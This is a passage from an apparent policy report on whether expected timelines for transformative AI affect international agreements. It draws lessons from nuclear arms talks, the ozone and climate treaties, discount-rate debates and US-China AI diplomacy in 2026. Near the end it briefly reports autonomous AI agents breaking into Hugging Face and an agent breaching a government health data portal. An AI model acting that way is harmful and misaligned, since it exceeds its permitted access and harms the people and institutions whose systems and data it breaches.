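This section includes these cases because they are relevant to the question, so they are not a fair sample of arms negotiations. They are also not independent, because they involve the same two rivals and some of the same people. Nobody could use them to estimate how much a forecast changes the chance of agreement, or when agreement is most likely. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that even within the Baruch case, one large shock could have changed the outcome, so they recommend studying how officials reasoned instead of relying on whether those officials succeeded.

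Historians also know much more about American reasoning than Soviet reasoning. Stalin had a better idea than Truman of when the Soviet bomb would be ready, but there is little evidence of how this affected his negotiating position. A study based mainly on American documents may overstate how much American forecasts affected the outcome.

Ease of verification may also explain the pattern. The only agreement of the four that limited what it set out to limit was also the easiest to check from outside. But easy verification was not enough by itself, since Fermi and Rabi's proposal on the hydrogen bomb had the same advantage and was not adopted. There are too few cases to separate the effect of verification from the effects of timing, trust and a recent crisis.

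Forecasts of transformative AI also differ from most of these nuclear forecasts because they concern something nobody has built. In the Baruch and MIRV cases, the weapon already worked and officials wanted to know when a rival would copy it. Only the hydrogen bomb debate of 1949 involved similar uncertainty about whether the technology was possible. Gordin points out that predicting the Soviet bomb was easier than predicting AI, because the Americans were watching one country and knew every detail of the technology, yet they still got it wrong. He adds that corporate secrecy now has the same role that military secrecy had then, and that people who forecast artificial general intelligence often leave unclear what they are predicting.

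The analogy with AI is weak in other ways, several of which Zaidi and Dafoe discuss. Governments funded and controlled the early nuclear programmes, but private companies build most AI systems and are likely to keep advancing the science whatever governments do. An agreement between two presidents would therefore also have to change the behaviour of firms that did not negotiate it.

AI is also much more useful in ordinary life than nuclear technology was in the 1940s. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the earlier draft behind the Baruch Plan, proposed separating civilian from military uses by "denaturing" uranium, which meant mixing in another form of the metal so that the fuel could run a power station but not a bomb. Denaturing did not work as hoped. Separating safe from dangerous AI may be even harder, since the same model can help a chemist design a medicine or a poison.

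Other countries could detect nuclear tests because the tests released radioactive debris or shook the ground, and foreign sensors could observe MIRV tests. A training run uses large amounts of electricity and many chips, but an outside observer can't easily tell what a data centre is training or how capable the result will be. A ban on the largest training runs would therefore need some of the inspection that the Partial Test Ban avoided.

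The world had also seen what atomic bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki before Baruch spoke. Governments may have to decide about AI before they see such a clear example of its dangers.

Once a country could survive a nuclear attack and still destroy its enemy, more bombs gave it little further advantage, which made limits easier to accept. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which improvements in AI would likewise add little. A government that expects each improvement to bring more power has less reason to accept a cap, however accurate its forecast.

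## What do the ozone and climate talks show about distant harm?

The governments that agreed to limit ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987 had seen no disaster comparable to Hiroshima. Scientists had not yet proved that the chemicals were to blame for ozone loss, and the worst of the predicted harm was decades away, but the treaty still worked. Governments negotiating over climate change also faced a distant and uncertain harm, yet have achieved far less.

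### An ozone treaty before the proof

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In the 1970s scientists suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying it. The UN Environment Programme adopted a plan for research and monitoring in 1977 and decided in 1981 to draft a convention, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments agreed to cooperate on research but did not commit to cutting CFCs.

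IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* reports that this disappointed many people. But the Vienna conference also passed a resolution setting 1987 as the target for a binding protocol. Central College's *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019) reports that Denmark, West Germany and the Netherlands helped carry the resolution despite opposition from European industry. In May 1985, two months after the conference, a report in Nature announced a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

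Formal talks on the Montreal Protocol began in December 1986, and governments signed it on 16 September 1987. They promised to freeze their consumption of CFCs and then halve it over roughly a decade. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) counts nine months from the start of formal talks to signature, less than any of the nine treaties in the earlier table took. Counting from the 1981 decision, the protocol took about six years.

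Richard Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator in the ozone talks, told the US Senate that governments had accepted substantial short-term costs to prevent dangers based on scientific theories rather than proven facts. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023) also describes the proof as not yet conclusive. The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre adds that the cost of acting was also uncertain when the talks began.

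Governments were able to correct the terms of the Montreal Protocol after signing it. After a 1989 scientific assessment found the planned cuts inadequate, the parties agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely. The United States and Europe had stopped producing CFCs for domestic use by 1996. In 2016 the parties extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons, which do not harm the ozone layer but warm the climate. ADST, an American archive of diplomatic history, counts 197 parties to the two ozone treaties, including every member of the United Nations.

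### Why the ozone talks succeeded

Governments had already set the 1987 target before they heard about the ozone hole. Alarm over the hole usually gets the credit for the cuts agreed at Montreal, because the Vienna agreement, reached just before the discovery, contained none. Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, cites an American poll from the winter after the Montreal signing in which ozone ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems and fewer than half of Americans expressed serious concern about it. Benedick recalls that even during the talks, few observers thought strong controls were possible. The hole could still have helped, since officials may have been more frightened than the public.

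Cheap substitutes are a second explanation. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that progress on alternatives to CFCs began long before the protocol and made it easier for governments to act. The economist Scott Barrett, who also worked on the threshold experiments described earlier, argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that the companies that made CFCs were also best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty opened a new market for them when it closed the old one. Still, European industry had fought the idea in 1985, so not all companies saw the replacements as an opportunity from the start.

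It also helped that the main bargain was between only two parties, the United States and the European Community. But production could have moved to other countries if they had stayed out, and India was planning to make more CFCs.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to ban trade with non-members in CFCs and products containing them. From 1990 they also paid poorer countries' costs of complying, and by July 2007 rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that India joined in 1992 because its potential export market was shrinking and the treaty offered it money. Barrett notes that the parties never had to impose the trade ban because the threat was enough.

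With only one success to study, nobody can measure how much each of these causes contributed. The trade ban and the payments best explain why nearly every country joined, but they can't explain why the first governments wanted a treaty. Substitutes and the small number of main parties seem more important in explaining that. Barrett calls the starting conditions "unusually favourable" because ozone loss would harm every country and replacing CFCs cost little by comparison.

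AI talks share only some of these conditions. Two governments again matter most, but AI companies would have no substitute to sell if a halt stopped them from building more capable AI. This would change if researchers found a way to build safer systems that customers valued as highly, and if the leading AI companies were best placed to build them.

### Deadlines in the climate talks

Climate negotiators met three of the four main deadlines that governments set for them.

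| Deadline | Who set it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rio summit, June 1992 | UN General Assembly, 1990 | Governments adopted the Framework Convention in May 1992, without binding cuts |
| Kyoto, December 1997 | Berlin conference, 1995 | They agreed on binding limits for industrialised countries only |
| Copenhagen, December 2009 | Bali conference, 2007 | They reached no treaty and only "took note" of a political accord |
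| Paris, December 2015 | Durban conference, 2011 | They adopted an agreement under which each country chooses its own target |

States met these deadlines partly by asking less of each other. By 2008 almost every state had joined the Framework Convention, and Barrett points out that all its members complied perfectly because it did not require them to reduce emissions.

Before the Kyoto Protocol, the European Union offered to cut its emissions by 15% if other rich countries did the same. They refused, and the EU settled for 8%. The protocol required industrialised countries to cut emissions by an average of about 5% from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. It set no limits for China or India, which President George W. Bush gave as a reason for opposing it. The United States never ratified it. Canada did, but in 2005 its emissions were 30% above its target.

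The Copenhagen deadline mattered because Kyoto's limits would expire in 2012, and countries needed time to ratify a successor. Barrett warned in 2008 that the timetable was ambitious, partly because a new American administration would replace the US negotiating team midway. World leaders attended the conference, but rich and poor countries could not agree on who should be bound to cut emissions. In the last hours, a small group of leaders wrote an accord, but a few delegations blocked its formal adoption.

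The Paris talks avoided that dispute by letting each government set its own target. The resulting agreement has no penalty for missing a target or choosing an easy one. Barrett told Inside Climate News that other countries barely reacted when India announced, shortly before the talks, that it planned to double its coal production.

Countries were worse at meeting deadlines for results than deadlines for agreeing on texts. A conference in Toronto in 1988 called for global carbon dioxide emissions to fall by 20% by 2005, but by 2004 they had risen by 32%. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each made a unilateral promise to meet the Toronto target, and all four missed it.

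This suggests that a deadline in AI talks will probably produce a document but won't determine how strict its terms are. The deal that ended the weapons talks in Geneva fits this pattern. Montreal is the exception, since governments met the 1987 target with real cuts. They had substitutes available, which climate negotiators lacked.

### Making membership pay

Barrett attributes the difference between Montreal and Kyoto to the incentives they created. He argues that a treaty must require large changes and still get countries to join and comply. Progress on one requirement often weakens another. After the United States rejected Kyoto, for example, Canada and Japan would ratify only if they received generous credit for the carbon their forests absorbed. This kept them in the treaty but reduced its effect.

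Kyoto's main penalty shows how weak enforcement can be. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the next limit needed that country's consent, so it could insist on one loose enough to cancel the penalty. It could also exceed the new limit and carry the penalty forward again.

Barrett contrasts this with a trade dispute. In 2002 the United States imposed steel tariffs that broke the rules of the World Trade Organization. The European Union prepared tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the next presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

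A trade ban like Montreal's would be much harder to use against carbon emissions. Customs officers can identify CFCs, but they can't easily tell how much carbon a factory emitted to make a chair. A ban broad enough to force countries to join might also start a trade war. Barrett therefore prefers separate agreements for individual gases and industries, each with suitable enforcement.

Advanced AI chips are more like CFCs than like carbon, because governments could define them and control their sale. A group of states that included the main chip producers could sell only to members, which would give countries that import chips a strong reason to join. The threat of losing access would have less effect on the United States and China, the two governments that matter most. Other states could hardly cut the United States off from chips its own companies design, and the United States already restricts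 sales to China, so China would lose little more by staying outside. An offer to relax those restrictions might work better with China.

Barrett also argues that agreements between two countries are easier to enforce than global ones, because the injured side can punish the offender without hurting anyone else. If most frontier AI work stays in the United States and China, each could resume its own large training runs if the other violated a cap. That would hurt both of them, and perhaps everyone else, so it is a less convenient punishment than a tariff.

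Slow punishment is a bigger problem. The steel dispute lasted well over a year before the United States gave way. By the earlier formula for repeated games, punishment that slow could sustain an AI deal only if both sides expected transformative AI to take longer than that to arrive. But one of Barrett's objections to Kyoto matters less when the harm is near. He calls five-year limits unsuitable because a new coal plant runs for 40 or 50 years. If short timelines are right, a five-year AI agreement might cover much of the dangerous period.

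### What a loss in a hundred years is worth today

Governments also disagreed about how much they should pay now to prevent harm to people not yet born. In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern called for urgent and deep cuts in emissions. Nordhaus (2006) replied in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* that this conclusion depended on an extremely low discount rate.

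Economists often calculate the discount rate r with a formula named after Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + ηg

Here g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, η measures how much less an extra pound is worth to people as they get richer, and ρ is a discount on people's welfare simply because it comes later. Stern expected consumption to grow by 1.3% a year, set η at 1, and set ρ at only 0.1%, to allow for the chance that humanity would die out. This gave a rate of 1.4%. CORE Econ's *Unit 9 Lenders and borrowers and differences in wealth* gives Nordhaus's rate as 4.3%, which is higher mainly because he set ρ at 3%. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) puts Nordhaus's long-term rate at 4.5%.

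The table shows what a loss of 100 counts for today at each rate.

| Years until the loss | At 1.4% | At 4.5% | First figure divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93 | 80 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 76 | 41 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 11 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 25 | 1 | 20 |

Nordhaus tested how much the rate mattered in his own model of the climate and the economy. His usual assumptions gave a carbon price of about $17 a ton. When he changed only ρ, to Stern's 0.1%, the price rose to $159. He then kept ρ at 0.1% but raised η until the model matched real interest rates and savings again, and the price fell to about $20.

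He also argued that Stern's assumptions had absurd consequences. If scientists found that climate change would reduce world output by 0.01% from 2200 onwards, Stern's method would justify spending 15% of a year's world consumption now to prevent it. Yet by Stern's own forecast, people in 2200 would be about twelve times as rich as people in 2006.

Stern's defenders answer that market interest rates reflect people's impatience about their own consumption, which doesn't justify caring less about other people's. Nordhaus replies that treating generations equally is only one of several reasonable ethical views. Economists have since moved closer together. Drupp and colleagues surveyed more than 200 experts and found that the median recommended discount rate was 2%. More than three-quarters considered that rate acceptable, although individual recommendations ranged from 0 to 10%.

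The dispute over discount rates matters much less for harm that may come within five years. Moving from Nordhaus's rate to Stern's raises the present value of the loss by only 16%. The forecast of when transformative AI will arrive has a larger effect. By the earlier calculation, the chance that it arrives within five years is 58% if the median forecast is four years and 16% if the median is twenty, so the shorter forecast makes the expected loss more than three and a half times as large.

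Discounting alone can't justify delay in this case. Later costs count for less, so at a 4.5% discount rate a government saves about 4% of an agreement's cost by postponing it for a year. But if the median time until transformative AI arrives is four years, there is a 16% chance that it arrives and does the harm during that year, while the government is unprotected. The saving would outweigh that risk only if the agreement cost nearly four times as much as the harm it prevented, and such an agreement would never be worth signing. A government that wants to wait has to argue that harm is unlikely, that the agreement would not prevent it, or that it would learn enough in the meantime to justify the delay.

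The discount rate matters more if the harm never ends. A loss of 1 a year that begins after five years and continues forever is worth 67 today at a discount rate of 1.4%, but only 18 at 4.5%. The higher rate could therefore persuade a government that an agreement isn't worth its cost. But if an agreement is worth signing now, the higher rate still gives no reason to delay it.

Stern's 0.1% for extinction and the hazard rate λ in the bargaining models both discount later benefits because those benefits may never come. A government could make a serious mistake by adding a large risk of AI catastrophe to its discount rate in the same way. The years after AI arrived would then look almost worthless, and so would an agreement that made them safer. But if the agreement reduces the risk, that reduction is one of its benefits.

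Official guidance may also come to treat protection against disasters differently from ordinary projects. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) advised the UK Treasury to discount most projects at 3% but to use 1.5% for protection against severe society-wide risks, such as pandemics. An AI agreement might qualify for the lower rate, but this would make only a modest difference over five years. A loss of 100 five years from now would count as 86 today at 3% and 93 at 1.5%.

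Politicians may discount the future far more steeply than any of these economists do. Such steep discounting could explain why a government delays, but it would be hard to defend in public.

Nordhaus also warned that a government with a very low discount rate might start a war now over a shift in the balance of power two centuries away. This matches the earlier models of a decisive lead, in which a state that cares more about its later losses has more reason to attack. If transformative AI is only a few years away, even a government with an ordinary discount rate could reason this way.

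### Why institutions handle long problems badly

Discounting explains only part of the delay over climate change, since even Nordhaus recommended larger cuts than governments were making. The political scientist Thomas Hale looks for political explanations in *Long Problems* (2024), which is about problems whose effects come long after their causes. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' review of the book lists the three obstacles he identifies.

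Hale calls the first the early action paradox. Governments have to act before anyone feels the effects, when the danger is still uncertain and few voters are thinking about it. He told the Observatoire du multilatéralisme that both conditions are "kisses of death" in politics. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Long Problems* explains that acting has known costs but unknown benefits, so those who would pay most try to obstruct it.

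The second obstacle, shadow interests, is that unborn people can't vote or lobby. The third, institutional lag, is that a long-term problem needs lasting institutions, but the problem may change so that they no longer suit it.

Opponents of a long-term policy also have an easier task than its supporters. *Hale on why climate stability advocates are often confounded* (Milan, 2024) quotes Hale as writing that supporters must defend such a policy permanently, while opponents need only one victory to block it.

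The early action paradox applies to AI even if the harm is near. Governments would still have to act before a disaster, and AI companies would know what a cap cost them long before anyone knew what it had prevented. But AI now gets attention. Mythos alarmed both the US and Chinese governments in 2026, whereas fewer than half of Americans were worried about ozone when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. That treaty also shows that governments can overcome the paradox when acting is fairly cheap.

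Shadow interests matter much less if transformative AI is four years away, because most of the people at risk are already alive and many of them can vote. A leader who expects to leave office in two years may still neglect those people. If AI could also harm later generations, they have no more say over it than they do over the climate.

Slow institutions are probably a bigger problem for AI than for climate. A climate treaty that takes ten years to negotiate can still prevent most of the warming that would otherwise follow. Ten-year talks on AI would probably finish too late if the median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is four years from now. Even a treaty finished in time could quickly go out of date if it defined dangerous systems by the computing power that today's methods need.

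Hale expects policies to meet more resistance the further a problem's effects reach into the future. If he is right, governments should become more willing to act as the expected date of transformative AI gets closer, which would support the part of the middling-horizon hypothesis about distant dates. The ozone and climate talks can't test the part about very near dates, because negotiators in neither case expected the main harm to arrive before they could finish negotiating.

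## What do governments believe about AI timelines, and how have they negotiated so far?

If Hale is right, governments should take AI talks more seriously as they come to expect transformative AI sooner. Checking this requires knowing when each government expects it, and hardly any have said. A few officials have named dates, though not always on behalf of their governments. For the rest, one has to infer beliefs from what governments do, and most of their actions are consistent with more than one belief.

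### Dates that officials have given

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave one of the nearest dates. She told a budget conference in May 2025 that when the EU negotiated its current budget, officials thought AI would approach human reasoning around 2050, and that they now expected this in 2026. Six months later, her Commission proposed delaying the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems by up to 16 months. That proposal is easier to explain if officials saw her forecast as a reason to race than if they saw it as a reason for caution.

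In the United States, Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, told the New York Times in March 2025 that extraordinarily capable systems would quite likely arrive during Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Two months later, Vice President JD Vance told the same newspaper that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI overtakes people within about three years. The subject worried him, but he did not say whether he accepted the date. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in August 2025 that forecasts of a rapid take-off had proved wrong.

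Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that "SI", his word for AI in general, was the biggest technological change since the industrial revolution and that Americans had just invented it, according to Interfax-Ukraine. That is very close to the definition of transformative AI used here, so on a literal reading he thinks it has already arrived. But he was probably praising American companies rather than making a forecast. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads much of the AI diplomacy with China, talks more about rivals than about when transformative AI will arrive. Seth (2026) reported in June that Bessent sees China getting ahead as America's "biggest risk" on AI.

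The British government has come closest to treating the arrival date of transformative AI as a range. In 2023 its Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030, including one in which a company claims to have built artificial general intelligence and another in which AI falls short of expectations. The office gave no probabilities, so its scenarios can't be turned into a hazard rate.

### What Beijing's conduct suggests

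In his public statements on AI, Xi Jinping has talked about control but has not said when he expects transformative AI to arrive. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that he asked both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. A leader could say that about today's drones or about a superintelligence he expected in three years, so we can't infer Xi's timeline from it.

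Chinese planning documents suggest a slower schedule. The "AI Plus" plan that China's State Council issued in August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for an "intelligent society" by 2035. This looks like a plan to spread a useful technology through industry over a decade, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. China's leaders could still expect transformative AI soon, because a government can promote everyday uses of AI while also supporting frontier research.

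China's chip purchases are another clue to what Beijing believes. The H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, is the most advanced China can buy under American licences. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says that Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s while China tries to build its own chips, and he thinks China is probably many years behind in making them. A government that expected transformative AI within two or three years would presumably want every good chip it could get now. But Beijing may have other reasons to hold back, such as fear that Washington will later cut off the supply. Bessent was also defending American chip policy when he described the orders.

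American officials' descriptions of Chinese views are poor evidence too. On 24 September 2026, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China held the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi was at the White House the same day urging AI safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

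The bargaining models give a further reason for caution, since in them a government that expects transformative AI soon gains by hiding that belief. Public evidence can't show whether Beijing is silent because its leaders have no firm view, expect a long wait, or expect a short one and are hiding it.

### Middle powers

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the analyst Anton Leicht concludes from governments' response to a US chip framework that most foreign ministries were barely aware of what was happening in AI. The Biden administration announced the framework in its last days. It sorted countries into three tiers and gave only the first unlimited access to the best American chips. India was placed in the second tier, and EU members were split between tiers. Leicht argues that governments that understood how much AI would matter to their security would have fought hard over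 their placement, and he saw no such fight.

A simpler explanation for some of that calm is that governments knew a new administration was about to take over and may have expected it to drop the framework, which it did in May 2025. But it is still plausible, as Leicht argues more broadly, that middle powers care less and know less about AI than the two governments they would like to constrain, and so have little leverage over either.

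### Beijing in May, Washington in September

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the first meeting, held in Beijing from 13 to 15 May, lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. Fudan University (2026) nonetheless credits the visit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. The specialists consulted by DigiChina's *Forum* were unsure how promising the new channels for dialogue were.

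Relations around the visit were also less friendly than the ceremonies made them appear. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a White House memo in which Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of stealing frontier AI from American companies on an industrial scale.

U.S. and Chinese officials had started talking about AI by the time Xi came to Washington in September. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, even as Trump rejected guardrails in public. According to Berkowitz, Bessent focused on creating an incident channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before.

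The White House text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) both announce the dialogue and the incident channel. The governments differ on what to call the technology. The White House said that both countries had agreed on "super intelligence." China's foreign ministry, in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, said only that it respected the American wording, and it continued to write "artificial intelligence." CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides promised faster work on military crisis communications but made no major breakthroughs.

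Neither side said which incidents would count. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the channel would probably cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would bring in the two leaders quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems, and would separate research accidents from deliberate attacks. A government might warn a rival about a runaway program, since the rival could otherwise mistake it for an attack, but it would not announce an attack it had ordered.

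Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the relationship allows. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. The models of a decisive lead would predict much the same.

### Ten days in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent set out what Washington wanted from the next round. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, but warned against illusions about their differences. Exchanging testing methods would go further than a hotline because it could prevent incidents as well as report them.

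Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power from overseas data centres with chips they could not buy. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

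Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua, Xi called for human control of AI in general; its account does not mention military decisions. The report of an understanding on military decisions comes from Bessent, who described it in two different ways on American television the next day. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that SI makes, and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." The second version would allow smaller operations without human involvement. Without a text from either government, it is unclear which version the presidents had in mind, or whether Xi would describe the understanding the same way.

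Trump's own position also shifted within two days. At APEC he opposed any form of "globalist" regulation and promised that the United States would not allow it, but conceded that SI had some bad elements that needed careful management. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted him with Xi on this point. On 20 November he told reporters in Washington that SI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would therefore set up "joint guardrails, the two of us," according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

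These statements are compatible if Trump objects more to who makes the rules than to the rules themselves. He rejected an international body that could bind the United States but accepted a bargain with the one country that could match the United States. At the same appearance, he said he wanted China to get only older chips and would accept selling it none.

Tightening chip controls three days before a summit could be a way to get better terms in the talks. In the bargaining model, lowering a rival's breakdown payoff improves a state's terms exactly as much as raising its own by the same amount. The controls could equally come from officials who don't want talks at all. KJZZ reports that the cabinet was split, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in favour of selling American chips to China and Bessent more hawkish.

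China and the United States offered few new concessions during the year. By late November, China had not announced any outside access to its models, and the United States had not offered to bind its AI industry by treaty. Chatham House had thought both concessions unlikely. Meanwhile, Kokotajlo's forecast date moved more than a year earlier. If leaders follow such forecasts, they came to expect AI sooner and held more meetings, but did not offer larger concessions.

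### The multilateral track

Most other governments have worked through the United Nations and a series of AI summits. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military uses of AI. The panel's yearly report must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. It scheduled the Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Dialogue is meant for discussion rather than treaty negotiation.

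A shared assessment from such a panel might still narrow the gap between governments' forecasts. The climate talks had a similar body from 1988, and governments came to agree on much of the science long before they agreed on who should cut emissions.

The international AI summits have moved away from the subject of catastrophe. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain, the host, called it a "safety" summit. France held an "action" summit in February 2025, where the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, and India held an "impact" summit a year later. Leicht argues that the focus shifted because AI came to matter to more governments, which then brought their own agendas instead of following Britain's.

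In September 2025, during the General Assembly's annual meeting, more than 200 prominent people called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines for AI, meaning uses and behaviours that no country would allow. They included Nobel laureates and some employees of leading AI companies. The two UN bodies have no power to adopt such a list. On 23 November 2026, Guterres asked for a multilateral framework within a year. Even if governments met that target, the framework would come about eleven months after the red-lines deadline. The nearest thing to a red line between the two main AI powers is the understanding that Bessent described, which is unwritten and covers only military decisions.

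China has been more supportive of global institutions than the United States has. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. Leicht expects any Chinese-led body to fail without equally strong American support, because governments that joined it would risk their access to American chips and models. A government gives up less by supporting global rules when it expects its rival to reject them, so China's support is weak evidence of what it would accept in a real negotiation.

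### Calls to slow down

In 2026 some of the pressure for restraint came from the people building AI. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" called for slower development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. He wrote that AI systems were already starting to improve their successors. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that the frontier needed pacing.

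Trump's wish to leave super intelligence where it was came twelve days after Amodei's essay. Xi spoke that week about keeping AI under human control and making it benefit the public, according to ABC Color's *China y EEUU alcanzan acuerdo sobre carbón y establecen canal de diálogo* (2026), but both aims are compatible with any speed of development. So neither president took up the request that mattered most to Amodei. His argument is also an awkward basis for talks because he has long supported keeping advanced chips from China, and Chinese officials who already see American proposals as traps could easily see a call to slow down as another one.

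### The same forecast, opposite conclusions

Amodei and Vance both took short timelines seriously but drew different lessons from them. When asked in 2025 whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. People who doubt short timelines also disagree with each other. Sacks used the absence of a take-off to argue against the pessimists, while Narayanan and Kapoor want more international cooperation even though they expect AI's effects to take decades.

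| | Favours international cooperation on AI risks | Puts staying ahead of China first |
|---|---|---|
| Takes short timelines seriously | Amodei | Vance |
| Doubts short timelines | Narayanan and Kapoor | Sacks |

Since every cell has an example, belief in a near date is neither necessary nor sufficient for wanting to negotiate. It might still make people more willing on average, but four hand-picked examples can't show that. The examples also suggest that other expectations matter, since Vance's answer depended on what China would do, and Amodei's on what might happen if nobody slowed down. The earlier models treat these as separate inputs. A near date strengthens the case for a deal if both sides think a race is dangerous, and the case for racing if each side expects to win.

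Some positions also don't fit into a single column of the table. Bessent, for example, wants a dialogue and an alert channel, but he argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

Following one leader over time would be a better test. Trump went from expecting no guardrails in September to announcing some in November, and he gave no dates on either occasion. Domestic conditions had changed in between. KJZZ links the announcement to growing technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House cyber director, and notes that voters in both parties had just shown they opposed unlimited data-centre building. In the months before the September agreement, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Australia later said that an OpenAI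 agent had breached a government health data portal.

This fits Leicht's prediction that governments will make narrow deals in reaction to events rather than prepare broad ones in advance. But it is not strong evidence for the prediction, because AI incidents were so frequent in 2026 that almost any diplomatic step would have closely followed one. Leicht also warns that beliefs will keep shifting during long talks, and gives the EU's AI Act as an example. The Act began as technical market regulation, but when AI became politically important, leaders reopened compromises their officials had settled, and the law nearly failed. A government that comes to expect transformative AI sooner might therefore restart negotiations instead of finishing them faster.

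### How long leaders expect to stay

How long leaders expect to stay in power may explain the talks of 2026 better than their AI forecasts do. Trump has two years left in office. China removed its presidential term limit in 2018, so Xi, who is 73, could stay much longer. If Trump's median forecast for transformative AI were four years away, then at a constant hazard rate he would expect a 29% chance of it arriving before he left office. A leader who expected ten more years in power would get the same 29% with a median of twenty years. Two leaders with very different forecasts could therefore feel the same urgency, so it is risky to infer a leader's timeline from how hard he negotiates.

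In *Over the Horizon* (2017), the political scientist David Edelstein argues that leaders of an established power often cooperate with a rising one because the gains come now, while the threat is distant and uncertain. In his account, the rising power looks further ahead and cooperates to avoid a confrontation before it is ready. Several features of the 2026 talks fit this pattern. Trump came home from Beijing with aircraft orders and farm sales. According to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), Xi was trying to extend the trade truce and gain time. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, says Trump is Xi's "best option" for stopping further export controls.

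Edelstein's account fits the chip controls less well, since they reduce sales today to hold back a future rival. Different parts of the American government may have different time horizons. The departments of State and the Treasury helped to draft the latest restrictions while Trump was telling Xi that the two of them would never have a problem as long as both were in charge.

Ronald Krebs and Aaron Rapport, in *International Relations and the Psychology of Time Horizons* (2012), argue that discounting doesn't fully explain how leaders think about the future. They cite psychological research finding that people think about distant events abstractly, asking whether an outcome is desirable, and about near events concretely, asking whether it is feasible. On this view, a leader who thinks transformative AI is far off can easily endorse human control of it, while one who expects it soon starts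 to think about inspectors, exemptions and opposition from companies. A nearer date might therefore turn vague agreement into hard bargaining even if nobody became less willing to settle. The general language of 2026 would then suggest that both presidents still see the main danger as remote, though leaders also use vague language when they disagree.

Leaders with little time in office sometimes still act with the future in mind. Stimson made his boldest proposal on atomic weapons when he was about to retire. KJZZ mentions Trump's interest in a Nobel Peace Prize, and an agreement with Xi could help him win one whatever he thinks about AI.

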